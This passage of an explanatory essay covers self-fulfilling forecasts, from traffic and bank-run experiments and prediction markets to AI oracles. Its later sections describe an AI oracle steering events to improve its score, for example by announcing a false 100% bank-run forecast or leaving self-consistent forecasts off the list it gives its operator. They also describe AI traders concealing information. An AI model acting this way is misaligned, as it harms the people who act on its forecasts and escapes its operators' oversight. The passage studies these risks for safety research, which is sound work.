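Another 240 people shared the roads with AI agents, and everyone received the tip with the warning. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Like the resident who can predict the floods, the people benefited because others reacted predictably to a public message.

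None of these experiments gave each driver a separate random recommendation. Zhu and Savla (2022), in *An Experimental Study on Learning Correlated Equilibrium in Routing Games*, did this in a laboratory with 33 students, who each chose among three routes 100 times. Traffic conditions varied among five states, and a computer drew each recommendation at random, with odds that depended on the state. The odds were set so that following the recommendation minimized a driver's expected travel time if the others followed theirs. Zhu and Savla calculated that this policy lowers total travel time by about 13% compared with the equilibrium without recommendations.

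Participants followed about 87% of recommendations over the whole experiment. This is only weak evidence that ordinary drivers would do the same, because the researchers had told participants to follow the advice more often when its displayed rating was higher, and paid them more if their choices resembled those of earlier participants. Each student also took part alone among simulated drivers, so the experiment did not measure whether private advice reduces congestion in a real crowd.

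### How to find out what people react to

A forecaster who already randomizes can find out what people react to by varying the odds as well as the draw. Suppose the forecaster mixes 50% and 51% equally in some years, and 49% and 50% equally in others, and tells the town which mixture is in use. Three kinds of town would then produce different flood records. The first has a river that floods in 30% of years whatever anyone does, the second reacts to the average announcement, and the third reacts to the draw:

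| Mixture | Draw | Town has no influence | Town reacts to the average | Town reacts to the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% or 50% | 49% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 49% or 50% | 50% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% or 51% | 50% | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 50% or 51% | 51% | 30% | 0% | 0% |

People are reacting to the draw if flood rates differ between draws from the same mixture, and to the odds if flood rates differ between mixtures after the same draw of 50%. The forecaster should also repeat the comparison without disclosing the mixture, because people can't react to odds they don't know. People may learn what the draws mean, so the forecaster should make these comparisons separately for the early and late years.

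When people affect each other, the experiment has to vary the share of people who receive each message and compare whole groups, as Ezaki and colleagues did. Comparing individuals isn't enough, because a driver who receives a warning changes the traffic for drivers who don't. Ezaki and colleagues also changed the message halfway through some runs. When they replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times, nearly every agent took the less crowded road in the next round, and when they made the opposite change, none did. The agents were clearly reacting to the current message, but the change altered both the warning and the traffic information, so the result doesn't show which mattered more.

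The Wisconsin study of dropout predictions couldn't detect a reaction to the odds because the state didn't randomize. A school system that randomized labels near the cutoff could measure the effect of the draw directly. It would need about 1,000 students in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the graduation rate from 78% to 83% at the usual 5% significance level.

The flood forecaster is looking for a much larger effect, but gets only one outcome a year. If the draw had no effect and floods happened half the time, the chance that floods would match the draws ten years in a row would be 1 in 1,024, so a decade would be enough to detect a reaction as strong as the town's. A weaker reaction could take generations to detect in one town. Getting an answer sooner would require separate draws for many towns on different rivers.

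## What markets and experiments show about self-fulfilling forecasts

In many markets, the people who make forecasts also react to them. Farmers forecast prices to decide how much to plant, and how much they plant affects the price. Depositors who expect others to withdraw their money have a reason to withdraw their own. Economists have built theories of such situations and tested some of them in laboratories, including what happens when everyone hears a randomly chosen forecast. Their results help show whether randomness can steady people's expectations or only picks one of several outcomes that were already possible.

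### Rational expectations

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed that people in a market expect, on average, what the correct theory of that market predicts, an assumption economists call rational expectations. It describes a fixed point, because the expectations produce prices that match them. In the wheat market described earlier, the price in dollars is 12 minus half the price that farmers expect, so the rational expectation is $8. If the weather then moves the price up or down by $1, an expectation of $8 is still right on average.

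Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon had asked how a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction, but in Muth's theory the public allows for that reaction itself. Muth concluded that publishing a forecast would make little difference unless the forecaster had inside information, since farmers who already expect $8 learn nothing from a forecast of $8.

This conclusion is much weaker when a market has several fixed points. People can then be perfectly rational and still not know what to expect, because the right expectation depends on what everyone else expects.

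### Forecasts of profits and of bank runs

Suppose a share costs $100 and a trusted analyst announces that it will cost $110 in a month. Traders want to buy at any price well below $110, so the price quickly rises to nearly that level. The price forecast may come true, but anyone who hoped to earn 10% in a month is too late. Publishing a forecast of extra profit removes the profit, so the only such forecast that stays true after publication is zero. Zero is a definite fixed point, so the analyst doesn't need to randomize. Share prices still move unpredictably because news is unpredictable.

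A forecast of a bank run can do the opposite. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained why in 1983 with a model of a bank that invests in long-term assets but lets depositors withdraw at any time. Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, used a simplified version. Each of N depositors has $1 in the bank and chooses whether to withdraw early or wait. The bank promises r dollars to everyone who withdraws early. Whatever remains grows by a factor of R, which is greater than r, and the depositors who waited share it. If e people withdraw, the payoffs are

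- for withdrawing: r, or N/e if the bank runs out of money;
- for waiting: R(N − er)/(N − e), or nothing if the bank runs out of money.

With ten depositors, r = 1.54 and R = 2, this gives:

| Number who withdraw | Payoff for withdrawing | Payoff for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $2.00 |
| 1 | $1.54 | $1.88 |
| 3 | $1.54 | $1.54 |
| 5 | $1.54 | $0.92 |
| 7 | $1.43 | $0 |
| 10 | $1.00 | – |

Waiting pays more than withdrawing if fewer than three people withdraw, and less if more than three do. If depositors believe a forecast of no withdrawals, they all wait and receive $2. If they believe a forecast of ten, they all withdraw and receive $1. Both forecasts are self-consistent, and the bank's investments are equally sound in both cases.

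The response here jumps from no withdrawals to ten as the forecast passes three, as abruptly as the town reacts to a flood forecast. There is still a fixed point because the jump is upward. A response function f that never falls as the forecast rises always has a fixed point, however much it jumps. To prove this, let s be the lowest number that is at least as large as every forecast p for which f(p) is at least p. Since f never falls, f(s) is at least f(p), and so at least p, for every such p. Therefore f(s) is at least s. It follows that f(f(s)) is at least f(s), so f(s) is itself one of these forecasts and can't exceed s. Hence f(s) = s. Alfred Tarski published a much more general version of this theorem in 1955.

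Purely self-fulfilling forecasts therefore never need randomness to be consistent, but the bank's accounts don't determine which consistent forecast will come true. Palacio-Vera draws from this the unusual conclusion that when everyone follows the crowd, a correct public forecast may be possible even if a correct private one is not, because publishing the forecast settles the outcome.

### Sunspot equilibria

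Diamond and Dybvig suggested that depositors might coordinate on a public event that has nothing to do with the bank's condition. Costas Azariadis in 1981, and David Cass and Karl Shell in 1983, had worked out the theory of such events. Economists call them sunspots because the 19th-century economist William Stanley Jevons believed that the solar cycle affected harvests and thereby caused business cycles. In a sunspot equilibrium, everyone acts on the event, and nobody can gain by ignoring it while the others act on it.

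A newspaper might toss a coin every morning and print either "few people will withdraw" or "many people will withdraw". If all depositors do what it prints, the newspaper is right every day. But depositors could also agree to do the opposite. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) note in *Ten Isn't Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* that this would be an equilibrium too, even though the newspaper would be wrong every day. The forecasts coordinate depositors only because depositors share an understanding of how to respond to them.

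The flood forecaster randomizes because no single announcement is correct. The newspaper doesn't have this problem, because either of its forecasts would be correct even if it printed the same one every day. Tossing a coin doesn't make its forecasts more accurate, and it harms the depositors. They receive $2 on half the days and $1 on the others, an average of $1.50. They could have received $2 every day if the newspaper had always printed the reassuring forecast.

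Depositors could also randomize separately. The bank-run game has an equilibrium in which each person withdraws with a probability of about 30%, which gives withdrawing and waiting the same expected payoff. But if depositors expect slightly more withdrawals than that, they all prefer to withdraw, and if they expect slightly fewer, they all prefer to wait. Any small departure from 30% therefore grows. Separate randomization worked well at the El Farol bar because people there wanted to avoid the crowd, whereas depositors want to do what the others do.

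### Testing sunspots in the laboratory

In theory, people can follow a meaningless signal without making a mistake. *Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) provided the first direct evidence that they sometimes do follow one. In its experimental markets, five buyers and five sellers could each trade two units. The buyers' values and sellers' costs were all high if the market price reached 150 and all low otherwise, so traders who expected a high price had reason to trade at prices that brought it about. Before each trading period, a public coin toss determined whether the announcement was "the forecast is high" or "the forecast is low".

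Traders followed the announcement every time in markets where they submitted bids and offers simultaneously and a single price cleared the market. They followed it only occasionally in markets where they could watch bids and offers arrive. Duffy and Fisher attribute this difference to the traders' conflicting interests, since some earned more at the high price and others at the low one, and those who could see the bids could try to push the price their way. When the announcements were "sunshine" and "rain" instead of "high" and "low", traders ignored them.

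Dietmar Fehr, Frank Heinemann and Aniol Llorente-Saguer tested an even simpler situation, in which two players each chose a number from 0 to 100 and earned more the closer their numbers were. Without a signal, players soon settled on 50. When both saw the same random signal of 0 or 100, they chose that number. But when each also received a private signal, they failed to ignore it and no longer coordinated on the shared one.

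Arifovic and Jiang asked when such signals matter most. They ran 18 sessions of the bank-run game at Chapman University in California, with ten depositors and 50 paid rounds in each. Every round began with a randomly generated forecast of many or few withdrawals, and the researchers told participants it was random. They varied r between sessions, which changes how many people have to wait before waiting pays more than withdrawing.

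When only 20% of depositors had to wait for waiting to pay off, almost nobody withdrew, whatever the forecast. Withdrawals averaged 0.21 after a low forecast and 0.26 after a high one. When 90% had to wait, nearly everyone withdrew, and the averages were 8.09 and 8.78. The forecasts had a large effect only when 70% had to wait, where the averages differed by 5.09. In four of the six sessions at 70%, depositors followed the forecasts to the end, with about one withdrawal on average after low forecasts and about eight after high ones. In the other two, they followed the forecasts for 20 to 26 rounds and then withdrew whatever the forecast.

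So a random forecast affected people's choices mainly when they were unsure what others would do. Arifovic and Jiang advise officials to choose their words with special care during a crisis. But in six practice rounds, the researchers set the number of withdrawals in advance so that every forecast came true, which may have taught participants to trust the forecasts.

### Larger crowds

Arifovic and colleagues repeated the game with 1,246 people in linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. Some played in groups of ten and others in groups of 78 to 90. The researchers counted a group as settled on an outcome if at least 80% of its members acted accordingly in the last ten rounds:

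| Share who must wait for waiting to pay off | Random forecasts | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | New draw every round | 3 run, 2 follow the forecasts, 1 waits | 4 run |
| 70% | Usually the same as last round | 4 wait, 2 run | 4 run |
| 50% | Usually the same as last round | 6 wait | 4 wait |

None of the 12 large groups ended up following the forecasts, and only two of the 18 small ones did. One large group mostly followed the first three announcements, but when the forecast changed again in round 39, too few people went back to waiting, and the group settled on a permanent run.

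Group size made little difference in the first paid round. With a new draw every round, for instance, 68% of people in small groups and 64% in large groups withdrew. Behavior in small and large groups diverged as people saw what others did. In a group of ten, three or four people can noticeably change the result by waiting. In a group of 85, it takes about 25 more people to have the same effect, so depositors in large groups have good reason to take the safe option.

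The results from the small groups also raise doubts about the earlier experiment. The second row of the table has the same payoffs and nearly the same pattern of forecasts as earlier sessions in which four of six groups followed the forecasts throughout, but this time none of the six groups did. With so few groups, chance could explain part of the difference, but coordination on a random forecast is evidently fragile even among ten people.

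These experiments give little support to the idea that random forecasts make expectations steadier. Where expectations did become steady, it was usually because people began to ignore the forecasts. A real forecaster may have more influence, though, because people usually wouldn't be told that the forecasts were meaningless.

### Why some markets settle and others swing

Other experiments have examined people's own forecasts without giving them a random signal. In *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004) placed 78 people in 13 artificial markets of six. Participants predicted the price each round and earned money for accuracy. In some markets a higher average forecast lowered the price, as when farmers who expect a high price plant more. In the others it raised the price, as when investors buy a share because they expect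 it to rise.

Apart from small random shocks, the price rules were mirror images. If the average forecast was m, the price was 60 − (20/21)(m − 60) with negative feedback and 60 + (20/21)(m − 60) with positive feedback. Both rules have a single fixed point, at 60. The cost of being wrong, however, was very different:

| Average forecast | Price with negative feedback | Price with positive feedback |
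|---|---|---|
| 40 | 79.0 | 41.0 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 80 | 41.0 | 79.0 |

With negative feedback, prices soon settled near 60. With positive feedback, participants quickly agreed with each other, but often on the wrong price, and most of these markets had long, slow price swings.

The theory of retraining would not have predicted this difference. If everyone forecast the last price, the distance from 60 would shrink by about 5% per round in both kinds of market. But people don't forecast that way. With negative feedback, someone who forecasts 80 and sees a price of 41 learns that the forecast was badly wrong, and a forecast halfway between the two is very close to 60. With positive feedback, a forecast of 80 leads to a price of 79, so the forecast looks accurate.

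Positive feedback also rewards people for following trends. Suppose the last two prices were 50 and 52, and everyone expects the latest change to repeat itself. Without random shocks, the price rises past 60 to about 69 before it turns down, yet no forecast is wrong by more than half a point. The economist Cars Hommes calls these outcomes "almost self-fulfilling equilibria". Unlike sunspot equilibria, where people choose among several fixed points, these have only one, and people wander far from it because their errors are too small to make them change how they forecast.

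The swings also occur when people trade. Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz, in *Bubble Formation and (In)efficient Markets in Learning-to-Forecast and Optimise Experiments*, compared participants who forecast prices, chose how much to buy or sell, or did both. Prices departed from the asset's fundamental value (the value justified by its expected income) in all three cases, and by more when people traded. In some markets, prices reached three times the fundamental value.

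A gradual self-defeating response pushes expectations back towards the fixed point, an advantage that is not visible in the threshold event. Experimental housing markets, for example, produced large bubbles when the supply of houses was fixed, but settled near the fundamental price when builders responded strongly to high prices. The supply response steadied these markets without anyone randomizing a forecast.

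### Influence and foresight outside the laboratory

On June 26, 2008, US senator Charles Schumer released a letter questioning whether the bank IndyMac could survive. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on July 11. Some blamed the letter for the panic, but the Treasury's inspector general later attributed the failure mainly to IndyMac's strategy of making risky mortgage loans on a large scale. Schumer may have caused the run, foreseen a failure that was coming anyway, or both.

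The same problem affects evidence from many announcements. Arifovic and Jiang cite research on politicians' statements about the euro area debt crisis between January 2009 and October 2011. Yields on Greek, Irish and Portuguese government bonds, relative to German ones, were higher when the statements contained more negative words and lower when they contained more positive words. The statements may have moved yields, but politicians also sound gloomier after learning of bad news, and the same news would raise yields by itself.

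Economists often try to separate panic from fundamentals, such as the quality of a bank's loans, by measuring how much of a crisis the fundamentals explain and attributing the rest to panic. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason did this for American bank failures in the Great Depression. Fundamentals explained the failures in the crises of late 1930, mid-1931 and late 1931 well, but not a large increase in early 1933. Panic could explain that increase, but so could weaknesses that depositors knew about but were missing from the data.

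A forecaster could measure how much publication affects outcomes by writing down all forecasts in private and publishing a random half of them. The forecasts themselves would not be random. Suppose an analyst picks 200 shares that should rise. If the unpublished picks beat the market by 1% on average over the next week, and the published ones by 4%, foresight accounts for about one percentage point and publication for the other three. This estimate would be off if investors sold the unpublished picks to buy the published ones, but it would still be far better than one based on a record in which the analyst published everything.

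### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if an event happens, and the public reads the price as the event's probability. If people act on that price, their actions can affect whether the event happens. A single forecaster who wants a good score may try to exploit this influence, like the pollster who understated the leading candidate's chances. Oesterheld and colleagues show that dividing the influence among many traders removes most of the incentive to do so.

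In their simplified model, each trader reports a probability, and the market's forecast is the average of the reports, weighted by how much money each trader has in the market. The event then happens with probability q = f(market forecast), and each trader receives a score based on their own report. With squared error, a trader who reports p has an expected penalty of

q(1 − q) + (q − p)².

If a trader has a share w of the money, raising p by a small amount raises the market forecast by w times as much. This changes q by w times the slope of f. At the trader's best report, such a small change no longer affects the penalty, which gives

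p − q = w × (slope of f) × (p − ½).

The error in each trader's report is therefore proportional to the trader's share of the market. For the election in which a confident forecast keeps the leading candidate's supporters at home, equally large traders would produce these results:

| Number of traders | Market forecast | True chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | 83.4% |
| 10 | 76.5% | 78.8% |
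| 100 | 77.6% | 77.8% |
| 1,000 | 77.7% | 77.7% |

A market with one trader is equivalent to the pollster, but with a thousand traders its forecast is very close to the fixed point, even though each trader still cares only about their own score.

One large trader can make the market's forecast inaccurate. Suppose someone holds half the money in the election market and very small traders hold the rest. The large trader reports 71.1% and the small traders report 79.7%, which is the true chance, but the market forecast is 75.4%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that one might then prefer to read the small traders' reports. But if everyone did that, those reports would influence the election instead of the market's forecast, and the calculation would no longer apply.

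The theorem also requires the response to be smooth, so it fails for the threshold event. Suppose every trader reports exactly 50%. The river floods, and each trader has a penalty of 0.25. If one trader raises their report even slightly, the average goes above 50%, the town puts up sandbags, there is no flood, and that trader's penalty is higher. A trader who lowers their report also does worse, because the flood still comes. Nobody has a reason to change, so the market forecasts 50% and the flood is certain, however many traders there are. This is the only equilibrium in which traders don't randomize. Because the town's response jumps at 50%, any one trader can change the outcome, and dividing the money among more people doesn't reduce that influence.

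Even with a smooth response, the theorem doesn't determine which fixed point the market will reach. For the bank whose chance of a run has three self-consistent forecasts, a market of 100 equal traders has equilibria at about 9.7%, 59.5% and 90.7%. The forecast at each is accurate to within 0.3 percentage points. Traders who had also bet against the bank's shares might prefer a run.

The outcome may depend on where the forecasts start, as with the newspaper that keeps updating its figure. A rumor on the first day of trading or a random public announcement could be enough to lead the market to 90.7% instead of 9.7%. We can't use the model to estimate how likely this is, because its traders report only once and all know exactly how people will respond. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open what happens when traders report repeatedly, as they do in real prediction markets.

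## Whether a randomizing AI oracle stops steering outcomes

An AI oracle that everyone consults has all the influence that a prediction market divides among its traders. If its developers reward it for accuracy, it can raise its score by predicting events better or by steering, which means using its forecasts to make events easier to predict. An oracle could steer, and do harm, even if its only goal were a good score. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, gives inflation, crime and mortality forecasts as examples of predictions that change what people do, and notes that in the worst case a dead person is easier to predict than a living one.

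### The best-scoring forecast of a bank run

Suppose the newspaper's AI system forecasts the probability of the bank run and maximizes the quadratic score, which for a yes-or-no event is 1 minus twice the squared error. A forecast of 0% or 100% that comes true scores 1, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 whether or not the run happens.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
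| 3% | 8.2% | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

As with squared error, the false forecast of 100% scores best. Compared with an honest 90%, it loses about 0.006 for inaccuracy but gains about 0.078 because it makes a run closer to certain. A forecast of 3% also beats both of the best honest forecasts, because it makes a run slightly less likely and understates the remaining chance. The score doesn't depend on what happens to the depositors.

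### How the scoring rule affects honesty

The best-scoring forecast is almost never honest in the sense of being self-consistent, as Oesterheld and colleagues proved, but the scoring rule affects how far it is from the truth. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the true chance is p. Let g(p) be the slope of G, and g′(p) the slope of g. If the oracle raises its forecast slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

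g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p).

The first term comes from the change in accuracy and the second from the change in the event. If the best forecast is strictly between 0% and 100%, the two terms cancel at that forecast.

The error is therefore

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

For the quadratic score, g(p)/g′(p) is p − ½, so the error is at most half the steepest slope of the response. For the logarithmic score, the ratio is at most about 0.22, so the worst error is roughly half as large as for the quadratic score.

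With only two outcomes, a designer can make the ratio as small as they like. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere. The steepest slope in the bank run is about 1.245, so K = 125 keeps the error within one percentage point. But the score then penalizes an error of a given size about a billion times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. An AI system trained on this score would have almost no incentive to learn to forecast chances near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a guarantee has this defect, because the penalty for a given error has to vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

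The repaired rule also leaves the oracle with a strong preference among the nearly honest forecasts. With K = 125, its best forecast is about 91.3%, which makes the true chance of a run about 90.8%. The mirror-image rule, which favors low forecasts, gives a forecast of about 9.5% and a true chance of 9.8%. Both rules keep the forecast within about half a percentage point of the true chance, but whoever chooses between them also decides whether the bank is likely to fail.

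With three or more outcomes, no such repair exists. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for any limit on how steeply people respond, there is an error that no proper scoring rule can rule out. This error shrinks no faster than the limit does.

### How large the errors are in simulations

The same researchers calculated the best forecasts for some simple response functions under the quadratic score. In the two-outcome case, they assumed that the true chance moves by α points whenever the forecast moves by one point. If α is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 80%, the oracle scores best by announcing 90%, which raises the true chance only to 82%. The worst case for this α is an honest forecast of 87.5%, where the oracle announces 100% and the true chance is 90%. If α is above one half, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%.

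One experiment used 1,000 randomly generated response functions for five outcomes. For each outcome, the probabilities that would result if the oracle declared it certain were drawn at random, and weighted averages of these gave the probabilities for all other forecasts. Of the 1,000 runs, 52 were stopped because they took more than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.100, with a median of 0.076. A forecast that gives one outcome seven percentage points too many and another seven too few has a distance of about 0.1.

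The error correlated only modestly with the strength of the oracle's influence (0.31) and depended more on the location of the honest forecast. These figures show that substantial errors don't require unusual response functions. They are little evidence of how often a real AI system would steer, because the simulated oracle knows exactly how people will respond and always finds the best forecast, and the responses are all linear.

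### Why a score-maximizer has no use for randomness

Suppose the oracle may randomize and people react to the draw. If it announces p₁ with probability w and p₂ otherwise, its expected score is

w × (score of p₁) + (1 − w) × (score of p₂).

This is a weighted average, so it can't exceed the better of the two scores. An even mix of 90% and 100% for the bank run scores 0.856, compared with 0.892 for always announcing 100%. The same holds for a mixture of any number of forecasts. An oracle that maximizes its score would randomize only between forecasts that tie for the best score, and it would gain nothing by doing so.

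Randomizing helped forecasters stay calibrated because one forecast could make up for the errors of another. But a proper scoring rule applies to each forecast separately, so if randomness is to keep an AI oracle from steering outcomes, someone other than the oracle has to impose it.

Hudson describes a case in which randomizing could save lives. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. No forecast for them is self-consistent, and the best-scoring one is exactly 70%, which denies them the care. If the hospital instead made the oracle announce 70% with probability 5/7 and 71% with probability 2/7, the forecasts would be right on average, and an average of 70% of these patients would die instead of 90%. But if the oracle always announced 71%, only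 20% would die, so randomizing prevents less than a third of the avoidable deaths.

Imposing randomness does not necessarily reduce steering, though. Suppose the oracle announces 90% when the honest forecast is 80%, and its operator tosses a coin to add or subtract five points before publishing. The public hears 95% or 85%, and the true chance is 83% or 81%. The average is still 82%, and the oracle's best forecast before the coin toss is still 90%. With a linear response, the effects of the two adjustments cancel exactly. With a curved one, they can change the amount of steering, but they would remove it only by coincidence. Noise large enough to drown out the forecast would remove the incentive to steer, but it would also make the forecast useless.

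### Drawing lots among honest forecasts

An operator could instead find all the self-consistent forecasts and pick one at random. This addresses a concern that Heitzig (2026) raises in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*. Several answers may be consistent, and the oracle could learn to steer outcomes through any rule it uses to choose among them. Heitzig doesn't object to forecasts influencing people, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely a startup is to succeed, and investors will read the answer. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be accurate once investors had read them, so an oracle that picks one is making a decision about the company.

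A lottery with fixed odds takes that decision away from the oracle, but the forecast it picks still affects whether a run happens. If the newspaper prints 10% or 90% with equal probability, each forecast is honest, but the overall chance of a run is 50%. Adding 60% to the lottery, with all three equally likely, raises that chance to about 53%. Always printing the lowest self-consistent forecast would reduce it to 10%.

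The risk also grows with the number of questions. If each lottery has a 1% chance of selecting a disastrous self-fulfilling forecast, the chance of at least one disaster in 100 questions is about 63%. Drawing lots is therefore most reasonable when every candidate is acceptable and the operator only wants to prevent the oracle from favoring one of them.

The oracle may also regain some discretion if it supplies the list of candidate forecasts. If it leaves out 10% and lists only 90%, the lottery can only pick 90%, and publishing that forecast makes a run 90% likely. The operator can check a listed forecast by publishing it and seeing what happens, but has no comparable way to notice a missing one.

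An oracle trained on the quadratic score would still score better by forecasting 100% than by giving any forecast on the list. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proposes a score that estimates only how far the forecast is from the probabilities it brings about. For example, suppose the oracle publishes the same forecast p for two similar banks whose depositors respond independently. Let y₁ be 1 if the first bank has a run and 0 otherwise, and define y₂ the same way for the second. The product (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p) has an average of (f(p) − p)², so it can serve as a penalty for inaccuracy alone. All three honest forecasts have an expected penalty of zero, while 100% has a penalty of about 0.003. The oracle therefore gains nothing by resisting the lottery or by favoring the forecast that protects depositors.

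### When people know the odds

If people react to the odds instead of the draw, the expected score is no longer a simple weighted average, because changing the odds also changes the event. Whether the oracle can gain by randomizing depends on which feature of the odds people react to.

If depositors react to the average announcement, the oracle still gains nothing by randomizing, because announcing the average every time would produce the same chance of a run without the extra error from varying the forecast. Its best choice remains announcing a definite 100%. The lottery between 10% and 90% is no longer honest. Its average is 50%, so the chance of a run is 47.6% whichever forecast the newspaper prints. The 10% forecast is about 38 points too low, and the 90% forecast is about 42 points too high.

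Randomness can even make steering more effective. Suppose depositors distrust randomizing so much that they all withdraw their money whenever they learn that the oracle is doing it. The oracle can then forecast either a 99% or a 100% chance of a run, with equal probability. A run is certain, and the oracle's expected score is 0.9999, higher than any definite forecast can achieve. This reaction is extreme, but it shows that publishing the odds gives the oracle another way to influence people. If an operator sets the odds, the oracle can no longer use them this way, but the operator still has to account for how the public reacts to them.

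### Training that holds the outcome fixed

Steering arises because a change in the forecast also changes the probability of the event, but training can ignore that effect. In *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson analyze methods that do this. A gradient shows how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect the model's score. A stop-gradient makes the training program treat part of that calculation as constant, in this case the probability of the event.

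Each training step then has three parts:

1. The oracle announces a forecast p, and people react.
2. The training program takes the resulting probability f(p), or an outcome drawn with that probability, as given.
3. It moves the forecast a small distance in the direction that would have scored better on that outcome.

On average, each step moves the forecast towards the current true chance, so the forecast can settle only at a fixed point. Ordinary training on observed outcomes has the same effect. If the oracle announces 60% and a run follows, training raises the next forecast whether or not the announcement helped cause the run.

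With small enough steps, nearby forecasts move towards any fixed point where the slope of f is less than 1. In the bank run, the slope is 0.4 at 10%, about 1.23 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Like the newspaper that keeps updating its figure, the oracle therefore ends at 10% or 90%, depending on which side of 60% it starts. If the starting forecast were equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, the oracle would have a 60% chance of ending at 10% and a 40% chance of ending at 90%, so the overall chance of a run would be 42%. In effect, this is another lottery, with odds that depend on how training begins.

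Small steps also help with steep self-defeating responses. If the pollster facing a strong underdog effect moves only halfway towards each result, the forecasts settle instead of swinging more and more widely. They go from 52% to 50.5%, then 50.9%, then 50.8%, which is the honest forecast.

If there is no fixed point, as in the hospital, the forecast keeps moving back and forth across the cutoff. With very small steps, it stays close to 70%, which is possible only if about 70% of the patients die on average. Without any randomization, the average death rate is therefore about the same as under the imposed mixture.

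Treutlein and Hudson prefer this kind of training to maximizing the score, but they consider it less safe than asking the oracle only about things it can't influence. A fixed point can be just as harmful when the oracle reaches it by accident, so the method is most attractive when the only fixed point is known to be safe.

As Heitzig describes it, the proposed Scientist AI program of Yoshua Bengio and colleagues builds a similar separation into the whole system. It trains a predictor without any signal that depends on the consequences of its deployed answers. A separate part of the system decides which answers to release, following criteria that people have written in advance and can audit. One suggested criterion is to release the answer with the lowest predicted probability of harm. For the bank, that would presumably mean printing 10%, which neither a lottery nor an arbitrary starting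 point can guarantee.

### How steering could return

Whether training holds the outcome fixed depends on details of the training method. In reinforcement learning, a system tries various answers and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Treutlein and Hudson point out that the usual methods, called policy gradients, would again favor the forecasts with the best total score, whether that score came from accuracy or influence. If an oracle started with forecasts around 90% for the bank run, higher forecasts would score better, and training would move it towards 100%. If it started around 10%, training would move it down to about 3%.

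Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even if nobody deliberately trains for it:

- The model may search for the forecast with the highest expected score, because its developers designed it to or because it learned to during training.
- Developers or markets may select among models by their results, and so favor those that steer.
- A model trained only on past events may behave differently once it can influence events.
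- Developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

Training an oracle on past events doesn't reward steering, because no forecast can change what has already happened. But for the same reason, the data can't distinguish an oracle that disregards its influence from one that would use it if it could. In a separate essay on oracles, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein call the first kind "consequence-blind". They consider it ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they don't know how to make training produce it.

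An experiment with small neural networks suggests that steering may be hard to undo. In each round, a network predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated person usually chose an action with attractive predicted results. Hudson first trained the networks in a way that accounted for how their predictions affected the person's choice. The networks learned to steer the person towards actions with predictable results. Their predictions improved for the chosen actions but got much worse for the others. The person also ended up with worse results than under a method that removed the incentive to steer.

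Hudson then took networks that had already learned to steer and cut the part of the gradient that ran through the person's choice. Their predictions became more accurate and the person did better, but both improved more slowly and by less than with a method based on competition between predictors. Holding the outcome fixed may work better from the start of training than as a later correction. These were toy networks with a random environment, so the result may not carry over to large language models.

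### Current language-model forecasters

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast real events, with rewards that could favor steering if the forecasts affected those events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative of its Brier score, the squared error of its forecasts. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for agents that update their forecasts on a series of dates. But *AlphaBet* trains on questions that have already been resolved, so a forecast made during training can't change the answer.

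*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) also uses resolved questions, drawn from news events 7 to 90 days ahead. It compares five proper scoring rules as rewards for training the same model, GPT-OSS-120b. In theory, all five reward honesty equally well when forecasts have no influence, but they produced different forecasters. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, while training on the logarithmic score gave the lowest calibration error. Training evidently doesn't just find the theoretical optimum, so we can't be sure these models would give the best-scoring forecast if they could influence events.

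Training on open questions would create a more direct risk. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes FutureWorld, a system in which a model forecasts events and receives its reward after they are resolved. If people acted on a forecast in the meantime, it could change the outcome and therefore the reward. The model couldn't increase its reward this way if nobody saw the forecast, or if people couldn't affect the event, as with an earthquake.

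No published study appears to have tested whether the language-model forecasters of 2025 and 2026 steer outcomes. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) examines a related question, whether AI traders in a prediction market act strategically. The agents sometimes concealed or misrepresented what they knew, but the timing of their truthful messages suggested they couldn't plan over several rounds. This is only weak evidence against steering, because the study concerned what traders revealed to each other, not whether they could change the event. An oracle could also gain from a single self-fulfilling forecast without planning over several rounds.

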